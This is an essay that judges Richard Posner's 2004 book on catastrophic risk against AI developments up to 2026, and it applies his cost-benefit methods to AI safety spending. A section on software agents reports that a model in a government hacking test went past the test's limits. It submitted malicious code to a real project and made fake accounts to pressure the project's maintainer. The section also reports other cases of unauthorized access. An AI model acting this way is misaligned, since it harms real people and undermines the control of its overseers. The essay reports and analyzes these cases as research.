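# Richard Posner's "Catastrophe: Risk and Response" (2004) on runaway AI, judged by events to 2026

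## What Posner said about AI in 2004, and how readers took it

Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) is a book about disasters that could end civilization or wipe out the human race. Posner was then a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit and a lecturer at the University of Chicago's law school. He was a founder of the economic analysis of law, in which scholars judge legal rules by their effects on costs, benefits and incentives. By the age of 67, he had written more than 45 books and 2,200 court opinions, according to Fortune's *Judge Posner takes book tour to virtual world* (2006).

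Posner gave a couple of the book's more than 300 pages to a takeover by superintelligent robots, one of the disasters it covers. Runaway AI, a label for this danger that Posner did not use himself, means AI that escapes human control and does great harm. Most of the quotations from the book that follow come from reviews that give page numbers.

### The plan of the book

Posner used "catastrophic risk" to mean a risk of low or unknown probability whose worst case could end civilization or humanity. In March 2005 he spoke about the book at Resources for the Future, a Washington think tank. Its summary of the talk, *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, described his subject as events that threaten all the world's people or a very large part of them, which would exclude a flood that drowns one city.

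The book has four chapters. Chapter 1 sets out the risks, and chapter 2 explains why governments and the public do so little about them. Two of Posner's reasons are that most people know little science and that false alarms have dulled their attention: "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention" (p. 111). Meanwhile, technology keeps making the dangers worse. As a sign of the pace, Posner notes at the start of chapter 2 that scientific and engineering employment in the United States grew 4.9 percent a year between 1980 and 2000, more than four times the rate for all jobs.

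Chapter 3 introduces cost-benefit analysis, which compares the expected costs and benefits of an action or rule in money. An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. For asteroids, Posner assumed a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000 that a collision would kill 1.5 billion people, valued each life at $2 million for the sake of argument, and calculated an expected cost of $12 billion a year. The world was then spending about $3.9 million a year on the problem (p. 180). Chapter 4 discusses remedies, including a court with scientifically trained judges.

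Posner sorted the risks by their cause (p. 21), and then chose one from each group for full analysis:

| Category | Risks discussed | Analysed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Natural catastrophes | Asteroids, pandemics, earthquakes, volcanoes | Asteroids |
| Scientific accidents | Particle accelerators, self-replicating nanomachines, genetically modified organisms, AI | Particle accelerators |
| Other unintended harms | Global warming, loss of biodiversity | Global warming |
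| Intentional catastrophes | Bioterrorism | Bioterrorism |

In the dangers listed alongside AI in the table, researchers make something new, it escapes, and it then spreads without help. The nanomachine danger, called "gray goo", is that a microscopic robot able to copy itself escapes and multiplies until it has eaten every living thing. With modified crops, the fear is that genes for weediness get into wild plants and make them aggressive. Posner thought of robots in the same way. Damage done by a robot industry in the ordinary course of business would belong one row down, with global warming.

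### The argument about robots

Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), a book note in the *University of Miami Law Review*, quotes the AI pages at some length. The argument starts with genetically modified salmon, which might "outcompete and destroy native species" if they escape into the wild (p. 38). On Stone's reading, Posner holds that robots with AI may one day be to humans what the modified salmon are to the native ones. The comparison doesn't require malice, since the native fish dwindle because a better competitor takes their food and space.

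Posner also compares chess to war, writing that "the game of chess is modeled on war" (p. 41). IBM's Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. It won the 1997 rematch by 3.5 games to 2.5. Posner then claims that "several generations from now" robots "may be able to beat any nation in a war" (p. 41).

The *Journal of Libertarian Studies* review, which the Mises Institute republished as Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), quotes a line about what the robots might do after winning. They might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", using mind control to rule out any revolt, as in *The Matrix*. Posner thought the problem in building a computer with the powers of a human brain "is not the hardware but software" (p. 42), meaning that processing power would come but nobody yet knew how to write the program.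 Stone suspected the program was closer than Posner thought.

The chess step is the weak one in Posner's argument, and he half conceded it. According to Stone, he noted that chess players face no shortage of resources and that the game allows only a limited number of moves. Both are large differences from war. Deep Blue won by searching through legal moves and replies, millions of positions a second, and scoring where each line led. War has no list of legal moves to search, and much of a general's work is deciding what to build, feed and fuel when everything is scarce. Stone adds that both chess players can see the whole board, a difference Posner left out. Poker, where each side hides its cards, is closer to war, and the computers of the day played it poorly. Stone's example is Loki, a program that as of 2003 was still far from challenging an expert at no-limit poker.

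Still, Posner's conclusion rests only on the idea that a machine had overtaken people at something they had long considered a mark of intelligence, and that machines might overtake them at other such things, so chess need not closely resemble war. Because Posner wrote "may" and gave no year, his claim is hard to fault, but it gives policymakers very little to act on.

A bigger gap in the argument is that robots able to defeat any nation in a war would not necessarily escape human control. They might be fighting for another army, and the catastrophe would then be a human conquest with better weapons, which Posner's scheme classes as an intentional harm rather than an accident. In Stone's paraphrase of the next page, someone might program a robot with an algorithm capable of enslaving or destroying humanity (p. 42), but Stone does not specify whether this would happen by mistake or on purpose.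 The salmon comparison adds the idea of escape, because the fish get loose and thrive on their own. These pages therefore rely on the chess comparison for runaway AI's power and on the salmon for its independence, and neither comparison shows that one machine would have both.

Posner gave no probability for any of this. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's summary, he gave none for human extinction either, beyond calling the risk "significant". He also gave no date. "Several generations" could mean human generations, which would put the danger late in the twenty-first century or after it, or generations of robots, which might last only a few years each.

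### How AI dropped out

*The Big One*, a 2007 essay by the law professor Edward Parson in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, gives the fullest account of how Posner narrowed his long list of risks to four. By Parson's account, Posner excluded some dangers, such as earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and the loss of biodiversity, because they were too small to count as true catastrophes. He excluded others because they would need decades of scientific advance before they became real threats, and Parson puts superintelligent machines in this group along with nanomachines.

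Among scientific accidents, Posner gave the full analysis to the strangelet scenario, in which a particle accelerator would produce a new form of matter that converts the whole Earth. His main example was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had been running since 2000. RHIC had a budget, an operator and published risk assessments, though the estimates in them varied widely. The Brookhaven team's upper bounds on the yearly chance of disaster ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500 billion, depending on the assumptions. Posner assumed 1 in 10 million for the sake of argument, then asked whether the machine was worth its risk.

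Posner probably dropped AI because it was distant in time and because he believed, as he writes at the opening of *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, the book's last chapter, that "there is time to prepare". The lack of a probability does not explain the omission, since he analyzed in full two other risks that lacked one. He held that nobody could attach a probability to catastrophic global warming, as Stone reports (pp. 49-50), and he admitted, according to the libertarian reviewer, to having no idea how likely a catastrophic terrorist attack was. Size does not explain it either. Posner put the damage from abrupt warming at a permanent loss of 20 percent of economic output, a figure so small that Parson could not see how the risk had passed the initial screening, and a robot conquest of the kind Posner described would be far worse.

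The book's publicity also came to mention the robots less. The publisher's description of the hardback, carried by booksellers such as Labyrinth Books, included conquest by superintelligent robots among the possible ends of humanity. The description of the paperback edition of *Catastrophe* (2006) omits them but keeps the nanomachines. A blurb is slight evidence of what an author thinks, but Posner also kept to a short list in his own talk in Washington. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* describes him working through four catastrophes, beginning with a bioterrorist plague that kills 100 million Americans.

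In later writing, Posner moved towards disasters that governments had already faced. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner, 2008) starts with the Indian Ocean tsunami and the flooding of New Orleans, and its abstract goes on to asteroids and abrupt warming. *From the oil spill to the financial crisis, why we don't plan* (Posner, 2010) groups the BP oil spill with the financial crisis and the Haiti earthquake as cases of catastrophic risk, a much looser use of the term than the book's. The article also describes a lethal flu epidemic as a risk "lying in wait", although the book had set natural pandemics aside.

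### Three readers of the AI pages

Complete Review's *Catastrophe* lists the philosopher Peter Singer and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz among the book's reviewers. Three less famous reviews are more useful on the subject of robots, because their writers interpreted the same few pages quite differently.

Parson did not object to Posner's dismissal of the risk from robots. He said Posner dismissed them quickly, and only teased him for discussing them long enough "to reveal a fondness for postapocalyptic fiction", with an affectionate account of *The Matrix*. Parson was harsher about the rest of the book. He called it "a mess of facts and ideas", criticized its valuation of human life point by point, and caught an arithmetical slip that had thrown off one probability by a factor of ten. He also rejected Posner's suggestion that climate scientists exaggerate to win funding. Because Parson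 was so critical elsewhere, his failure to dispute putting off AI is some evidence that the judgement looked ordinary in 2007, even to a scholar who thought the other catastrophes deserved more attention.

The libertarian reviewer came away with nearly the opposite impression, writing that Posner "is disturbed by the prospect" of superintelligent robots and also wants gray goo taken seriously. The robots come up briefly, after the four main risks. Earlier, the reviewer had called some of the book's disasters "outrageously unlikely", without specifying which. The reviewer's main objection is political. Posner is accused of using remote dangers to argue for a stronger state, when states, the reviewer points out, killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. Mentioning the robots helps make Posner look like a scaremonger, but the reviewer doesn't discuss whether they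 could ever exist.

Parson describes Posner's attitude more accurately. Stone also reports that Posner dismissed gray goo because the technology lay in the distant future, which is hard to reconcile with serious concern. The other impression is understandable, because Posner wrote vividly about dangers that he then dismissed. The libertarian reviewer also points out that Posner blamed science fiction for making catastrophes seem unreal while borrowing from it freely. The clearest example is his picture of robot rule, which comes straight from a film.

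Only one of the three, Peter McCluskey (2005), was disappointed that the book said so little about AI. In *Catastrophe*, a post on his Bayesian Investor Blog, he praised its arguments about asteroids and sudden climate change. He guessed that Posner gave AI so little room because expertise in law and economics could do little for "more of an engineering problem" that better laws were unlikely to solve.

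The guess does not fit the rest of the book very well. Posner wrote at length about deflecting asteroids, which is an engineering problem, and about particle physics, which is at least as far from the law as AI is. In those two cases, though, somebody had a decision to make. Congress could give NASA more money to track asteroids, and the Department of Energy, which owned RHIC, could switch it off. In 2004 nobody could identify an AI project that would lead to the robots Posner described, so he had no budget or closure whose costs he could estimate.

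## How far off was the danger? Posner's AI claims against the record

Posner believed the worst technological dangers lay decades ahead. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* he reasons that the total risk of disaster "will be greater several decades from now". He takes modest comfort in this because "there is time to prepare", but adds, "But we must begin." The passage is about catastrophic risks in general, but it fits what he wrote about robots. He put their victory over any nation "several generations from now".

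Stone thought AI might arrive sooner than Posner expected. He drew on the mathematician Alan Turing's idea that the brain moves between distinct states by fixed rules, so a computer could reproduce everything in it that matters for thought. If Turing was right, a program for thinking can exist, but it could still be centuries away. Stone took his date from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers able to reason by 2030 or 2040. If Posner meant three human generations of 25 years each, his robots would arrive around 2080. The two forecasts describe slightly different things, since a machine that can reason may be unable to win a war, but they imply very different amounts of time to prepare.

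### How to score a claim without a date

Posner's statement "may be able to beat any nation in a war" cannot be scored precisely as a forecast, because it gives neither a probability nor a deadline. "May" could mean 10 percent or 90 percent. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If the event happened, a 10 percent forecast would score 0.81 and a 90 percent forecast 0.01, with lower scores being better.

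This section uses four looser grades. A claim is borne out if events up to December 2026 agree with what Posner most plausibly meant, and partly borne out if they agree with one important part of it but not another. It is not borne out if events have so far gone a different way, and undecided if too little has happened to tell. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't count for or against Posner, because neither he nor Stone expected one by now.

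### AI's place on the list

Posner opened the book's first chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, by writing that an alarmingly great number of extreme catastrophes have a "more than negligible probability of occurring in this century". He gave no more precise date. In its blurb at Labyrinth Books, the publisher claimed that all the dangers listed, including robot conquest, "warrant serious thought".

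In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest prize for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatures do not show that the risk is large, and survey estimates of it vary enormously. But Posner claimed only that superintelligent machines were among the dangers worth studying, at a time when most legal scholars would have treated them as fiction, and events have borne him out. His choice of which dangers to analyze in full looks worse, since he left out both AI and natural pandemics.

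### Software or hardware

Stone agreed with Posner that hardware would not be the obstacle, partly because he expected DNA computing, which uses strands of DNA in place of chips, to supply the processing power. Graphics chips designed for video games supplied it instead. The two men differed over how far off the software was. Programmers wrote a learning procedure rather than a line-by-line program for thinking, and that procedure adjusted millions and later billions of numbers until the system's answers improved.

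Several advances since 2004 did depend on new methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of AI ability around the time these "reasoning models" came out in 2024. It also warned that the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

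However, the breakthrough that began the current period fits Posner's view poorly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its main ideas dated from the 1980s, so when Posner was writing, much of the software problem had already been solved on paper. Researchers lacked the computing power and labeled pictures to see that the solution worked. Hardware also accounts for much of the progress in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that better methods had halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but attributed more of the total improvement to the growth in computation.

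Researchers still disagree about the balance, now because AI has begun to do some of the research itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, studied this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check this very well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

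If the estimate is right, a large increase in research labor has produced a lot of progress without being held back by a shortage of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this to mean that chips are not yet a severe bottleneck, but thinks they could become one. He also suggests that many new methods may only work at large scale. In that case hardware and software progress can't be fully separated, because a researcher in 2004 could have thought of the right method, tried it on the computers of the day and seen nothing special.

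Moravec estimated the brain's processing power at about 100 trillion instructions a second and projected when computers would match it cheaply. Stone was therefore using a hardware forecast to argue that the software was near. That was a poor argument in 2005, but later events have supported it fairly well, because better programs did follow once the computing power was there. Posner was right that the software was missing, but wrong to treat hardware as the easy part.

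### The poker test

Stone's other objection was that war resembles poker more than chess, and that machines might have a long way to go in both. In poker, they needed about fourteen more years. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), described Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself. After a hand, it calculated how much more it would have won by taking the actions it had passed up, and made the better ones more likely next time. During play it planned for every hand it might be holding, so opponents could not easily tell a strong hand from a bluff. Over 12 days and 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, it won nearly five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands, a convincing margin at that level.

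Pluribus also supports Posner's point about software. Its basic strategy took eight days to compute on a single server, and Brown and Sandholm put the cost of renting that computing at about $144. With computing that cheap, the main obstacle must have been that nobody had thought of the method.

The program passed Stone's test, but the test turned out to have less to do with war than he supposed. By 2019 hidden information no longer protected human players, but war still differed from poker, which has fixed rules, a 52-card deck and a clear result after every hand. A computer can also replay poker as many times as needed to learn which decisions were mistakes, while an army cannot repeat a war to test its orders.

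### Several generations

Posner sometimes misjudged how advanced a technology was. Peter McCluskey pointed out his apparently mistaken claim that "primitive nanotech assemblers have been built" (p. 117). With AI, Posner probably made the opposite mistake and thought it was further away than it was.

The best-known measure of recent progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and estimates the horizon from a curve fitted to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. In March 2025 the best result was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the leading public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks,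 with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, some of which rest on few attempts or on estimates for tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than typical skilled workers, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress, which hardly matters to a dispute about generations.

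Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more serious objection. He compared projections from METR's results with OpenAI and Google data on the work AI does inside those companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, the projected lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. He also found that the companies' figures were growing more slowly than the projections. This is good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as three days of ordinary office work. It is a much weaker defence of Posner's timing, because even if the length of real tasks doubled only once a year, AI would close a 41-fold gap in about five and a half years.

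The type of task matters more for a claim about war, because current systems are weakest at the sort of judgement a commander needs most. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests that required judgement. When asked to design new evaluations of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result quickly, but it may take months to learn whether a military plan was any good.

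Some of the people building AI now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) very soon. The term usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Both men have spent their careers pursuing AGI, and their company profits from the belief that it is close. Legg did give a probability and a deadline, so readers can check his forecast in little more than a year.

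Moravec's dates look accurate for reasoning but less so for robots. He expected robots to develop in generations of about ten years each, from roughly the intelligence of a lizard to that of a mouse and then a monkey, with human-like reasoning last. Instead, machines could reason in text before any robot could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. Moravec's use of "generations" lends some support to the other reading of Posner's "several generations", as generations of machines. On that reading, Posner's robots would arrive around the 2030s or 2040s, and his claim could still turn out right.

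No robot army can beat every nation today, so the claim is undecided. If Posner meant human generations, the evidence so far counts against him, because machine reasoning has improved much faster than he seems to have expected. Progress on the other things a war requires, from supply lines to factories, may still be slow.

### Robots at war, and agents without bodies

Militaries now use AI in ways that would have seemed futuristic in 2004. Reuters reported in October 2024 that Ukraine had dozens of AI systems to help its drones reach their targets without a pilot. That year DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that AI had flown a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a human pilot, with safety pilots on board. In February 2025 the Associated Press described how Israel's military used AI, including American commercial models, to search intercepted communications for possible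 targets. These systems may make war deadlier, but people chose the wars and gave the orders, so in Posner's scheme the harm is intentional.

The more worrying signs of independence have come from software. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations.

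UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most severe case. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but no real-world harm followed.

Confusion might excuse this, since the model was being tested and may have taken everyone it met for part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility by rerunning the situation in a rebuilt simulation. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less marked results.

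Four earlier incidents are easier to excuse. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a hacking test, after the testers wrongly told it that it had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Such conduct was rare, at least in the records Anthropic searched, and the known cases come from tests in which the model's job was to break into systems.

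These incidents slightly resemble Posner's example of the escaped salmon, in that something people made acted outside the limits they set. AI systems have rapidly become more capable, and some have seriously misbehaved in tests, but none has yet escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. Posner pictured the danger as conquering robots, and events so far have not borne this out. Machines on the battlefield have mostly been used by human commanders, while the misconduct has come from programs without bodies. A later catastrophe could still involve robots, perhaps controlled by such a program.

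### The time to prepare

Posner's reason for thinking there was time is not very good. A growing risk of disaster makes the future more dangerous than the present, but it doesn't mean the dangerous period is far away. In the same passage he wrote that science and technology were advancing "at breakneck speed", which should have made him less comfortable. An ability that doubles every few months can look harmless for years and then become formidable within two more. METR's figures rose from one hour to 27 hours in twenty months.

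Still, Posner was right that there was time in 2004. More than two decades have passed without the disaster he described, and anyone who had taken his "we must begin" seriously could have done a lot of work. Few people did at first. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, the influential paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, launched the same year. New funders followed in 2017, when more than half the time between the book and the present had already passed.

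Some precautions are still taken only after something has gone wrong. UK AISI stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests only after a model had used that access against strangers. Anthropic searched its records for similar cases after learning that tests it believed were sealed off had not been. Neither precaution required a scientific advance. Laws and outside reviews of AI companies are also mostly recent.

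The claim that there was time to prepare was therefore partly right. There was time, but whether enough remains depends on whether forecasts like Legg's are right, and Posner gave no way to tell when it would run out.

| Posner's claim | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI belongs on the list of extinction risks | Borne out | Leading AI scientists and company heads now treat it as one |
| Software, not hardware, is the obstacle | Partly borne out | New methods were needed, but so was far more computing power |
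| The danger is several generations off | Undecided | No such robots exist, but AI is advancing too fast for human generations to look likely |
| It comes as robots that win wars | Not borne out so far | Armed machines have served human commanders, and the misconduct came from software |
| There is time to prepare | Partly borne out | There were at least two decades, and much of that time went unused |

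## Can cost-benefit analysis guide the response to AI?

Posner wanted governments to use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on preparing for disasters, even those whose probability nobody knows. He never calculated the costs and benefits for AI, so the AI figures below only illustrate his method.

### The price of extinction

The value of a statistical life is the money value of preventing one death. Economists infer it from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner imagines someone who would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Dividing $70 by that chance gives $7 million, the median estimate at the time for an American worker in the prime of life.

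For the least likely catastrophes, Posner cut the value he placed on a life to $50,000, because most of the world's people are much poorer than American workers and because he thought people would accept a tiny risk for almost no compensation (p. 166). He doubled the world population of six billion as a crude allowance for future generations and multiplied by $50,000, which put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion (pp. 169-70).

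Parson considered the cut Posner's "strangest proposal". Posner applied it to chances of death below one in a million, but the amount people pay to avoid a risk already falls in proportion to its size. By also lowering the price per unit of risk, he in effect counted the smallness twice. In his asteroid example, he valued 1.5 billion deaths from a likelier event at $2 million each, or $3 quadrillion, so on his figures the loss of a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as extinction.

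### The case against the collider

RHIC, the Brookhaven collider, cost $600 million to build, and Posner expected it to run for ten years. His assumed risk of 1 in 10 million a year, multiplied by $600 trillion, adds an expected cost of $60 million a year. To add up the yearly figures, he discounted them at 3 percent a year, which means he counted future sums for less than present ones. Stone sets out the calculation (pp. 140-42).

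| Item | Per year | Ten years, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $250 million | $2.1 billion |
| Running costs | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| Construction | | $600 million |
| Net benefit, ignoring the risk | | $400 million |
| Expected cost of extinction | $60 million | $500 million |
| Net benefit, counting the risk | | minus $100 million |

So RHIC was worth having if it was safe, but not if it had one chance in 10 million a year of destroying the Earth. This verdict is easily reversed. Posner later called the $250 million a "wild guess", and raising it to about $260 million would make the collider worth having despite the risk. Parson points out that lowering it to $200 million would make the collider a bad investment even with no risk. He also tried a safety estimate from CERN, the European physics laboratory, which put the yearly risk at no more than 1 in 500 million. The expected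 cost of extinction then falls from $500 million to $10 million, and RHIC is easily worth having. But Parson reckons that a conventional value of life would multiply that cost by 40 to 100, which would eliminate the surplus again.

Posner replied that his guess about the benefits was probably too high. RHIC's purpose was to satisfy physicists' curiosity about the early universe, and he didn't see why taxpayers should fund that. His position is coherent, but it makes the extinction risk almost irrelevant, since a collider with no benefits isn't worth $130 million a year however safe it is.

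### Running the sum backwards

Posner's other method, inverse cost-benefit analysis, is for risks whose probability nobody can estimate. It divides what society spends to prevent a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability that the spending implies. Spending $1 billion to avert a $100 billion loss implies a 1 in 100 chance of the disaster. If independent estimates are far higher, society may be spending too little.

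Spending $3.9 million a year on the asteroid risk, when the possible loss is $3 quadrillion, implies a yearly chance of 1 in 769 million. Posner's estimate of 1 in 250,000 was about 3,000 times higher. Nobody in Congress had actually estimated the odds at 1 in 769 million. In his talk at Resources for the Future, Posner attributed such neglect partly to an "imagination cost", because these hazards are "too weird for most people to take seriously".

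The same calculation for AI requires a figure for safety spending, and the available ones are poor. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarizes a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that supports spending at least $290 billion a year in the United States. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so the title implies that actual spending is below $290 million. If it is $100 million, and the loss from extinction is Posner's $600 trillion, the implied yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 6 million. If each of today's 8.2 billion lives is valued at $2 million, the loss is $16.4 quadrillion and the implied chance is about 1 in 164 million.

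AI researchers give much higher odds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its 2023 survey of thousands of them reports a median of 5 percent for human extinction or something like it, and 10 percent on one wording of the question. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), Posner insisted on comparing yearly costs with yearly expected losses. A 5 percent chance spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 3,000 times higher than 1 in 6 million. But Posner allowed the $50,000 valuation only for far smaller risks, so by his own rule the larger loss applies and the gap grows to a factor of about 80,000.

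The survey is weak evidence for these numbers because respondents had to put a figure on something that has never happened, and they did so before most of the recent progress in AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that worrying about speculative futures distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey could still be roughly right about the risk even if that complaint about priorities is justified.

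A newer survey covers smaller disasters, so it does not fill the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters. These figures cannot go straight into Posner's formula, because it requires a single loss and the survey's two thresholds imply very different ones. Fifty deaths valued at $7 million each come to $350 million, and $100 billion is nearly 300 times that amount.

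Even if the researchers overstated the extinction risk a hundredfold, expected losses at Posner's low valuation would still be 30 times the assumed spending. If spending were also ten times higher than assumed, expected losses would be three times spending. An undercount of that size is plausible. Posner's inverse method gave odds of about 1 in 500,000 for a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans. Reason's reviewer counted other spending that would help in such an attack, and got implied odds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. AI companies' spending on security and reliability is similarly hard to count, since some of it reduces catastrophic risk and some only protects sales.

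Posner's first method, which he used on RHIC, can also be applied to AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings the world benefits of $1 trillion a year.

| | Extinction costs $600 trillion | Extinction costs $16.4 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk implied by spending $100 million | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 164 million |
| Expected yearly loss at a risk of 1 in 2,000 | $300 billion | $8.2 trillion |
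| Yearly risk that cancels a $1 trillion benefit | 1 in 600 | 1 in 16,400 |

At a risk of 1 in 2,000, AI passes the test in the first column and fails it badly in the second. The result depends on the value assigned to a life, just as it could for RHIC. The test is also cruder for AI than for a collider, which is either on or off, because governments could restrict only the most dangerous AI systems and keep most of the trillion dollars.

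The weight given to a future loss also depends on how far away it is. Posner's robots, at three human generations from 2004, would be roughly 76 years away. Discounted at 3 percent, a loss that distant counts for about a tenth of its size, while a loss ten years away counts for about three quarters. In his 2008 chapter, Posner argued that if the worst effects of global warming were at least fifty years off, it made sense to wait for science to find a cheap solution. He also noted that crash programs cost more than gradual ones. The same reasoning would have supported patience about AI in 2004, but it favors acting quickly if the danger is close.

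### What the next dollar buys

Parson objects mainly that the inverse method compares total spending with total expected loss, rather than comparing the next dollar spent with the loss that dollar prevents. He traces the method to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 rule for negligence, which makes people liable for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Posner himself had pointed out in 1972 that the rule gives the best result when applied to the last dollar of precaution.

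If raising spending by 1 percent always cuts the probability of disaster by *a* percent, society does best when spending plus expected loss is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of spending reduces expected loss by one dollar, and spending divided by the loss from a disaster equals *a* times its probability. Posner's version is right only if *a* is 1. If nothing can reduce the risk, *a* is zero and the right budget is zero, no matter how large the loss would be.

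Posner accepted the point in 2008, when he called the result of his method "just a clue". He wrote that spending $1 billion might cut the expected cost of a disaster from $10 billion to $500 million, and that a second $1 billion would then be wasted even if it removed the remaining $500 million. Parson would tolerate the method as a rough guide when the two probabilities were orders of magnitude apart.

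Even if extinction is priced at only $600 trillion, $100 million is the right budget for AI safety research at a risk of 1 in 2,000 only if *a* is about 1 in 3,000. Doubling the budget would then reduce the risk by only about 0.02 percent of its size. Anyone who defends the present level of spending on economic grounds has to make the strong claim that safety research is this ineffective, or reject the estimates of the risk.

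Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, builds a full model that includes the missing term. He cites Posner's book as an early use of the value of life to argue for heavy spending against existential risks. In his formula, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the elasticity (Parson's *a*) times the risk times the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low inputs (an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption), the ratio is 1.8 percent.

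Jones's baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over about a decade. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, although it was zero in a third of the runs. He told Gilson (2026) that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and his suggested minimum of 1 percent of US GDP would be more than $310 billion a year.

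The runs that end at zero spending support Parson. If the risk over the decade were 0.1 percent and Jones's other baseline figures stayed the same, Jones would spend nothing. That risk, about 1 in 10,000 a year, still means an expected loss of $60 billion a year on Posner's low valuation. A huge expected loss therefore does not prove that more spending is worthwhile.

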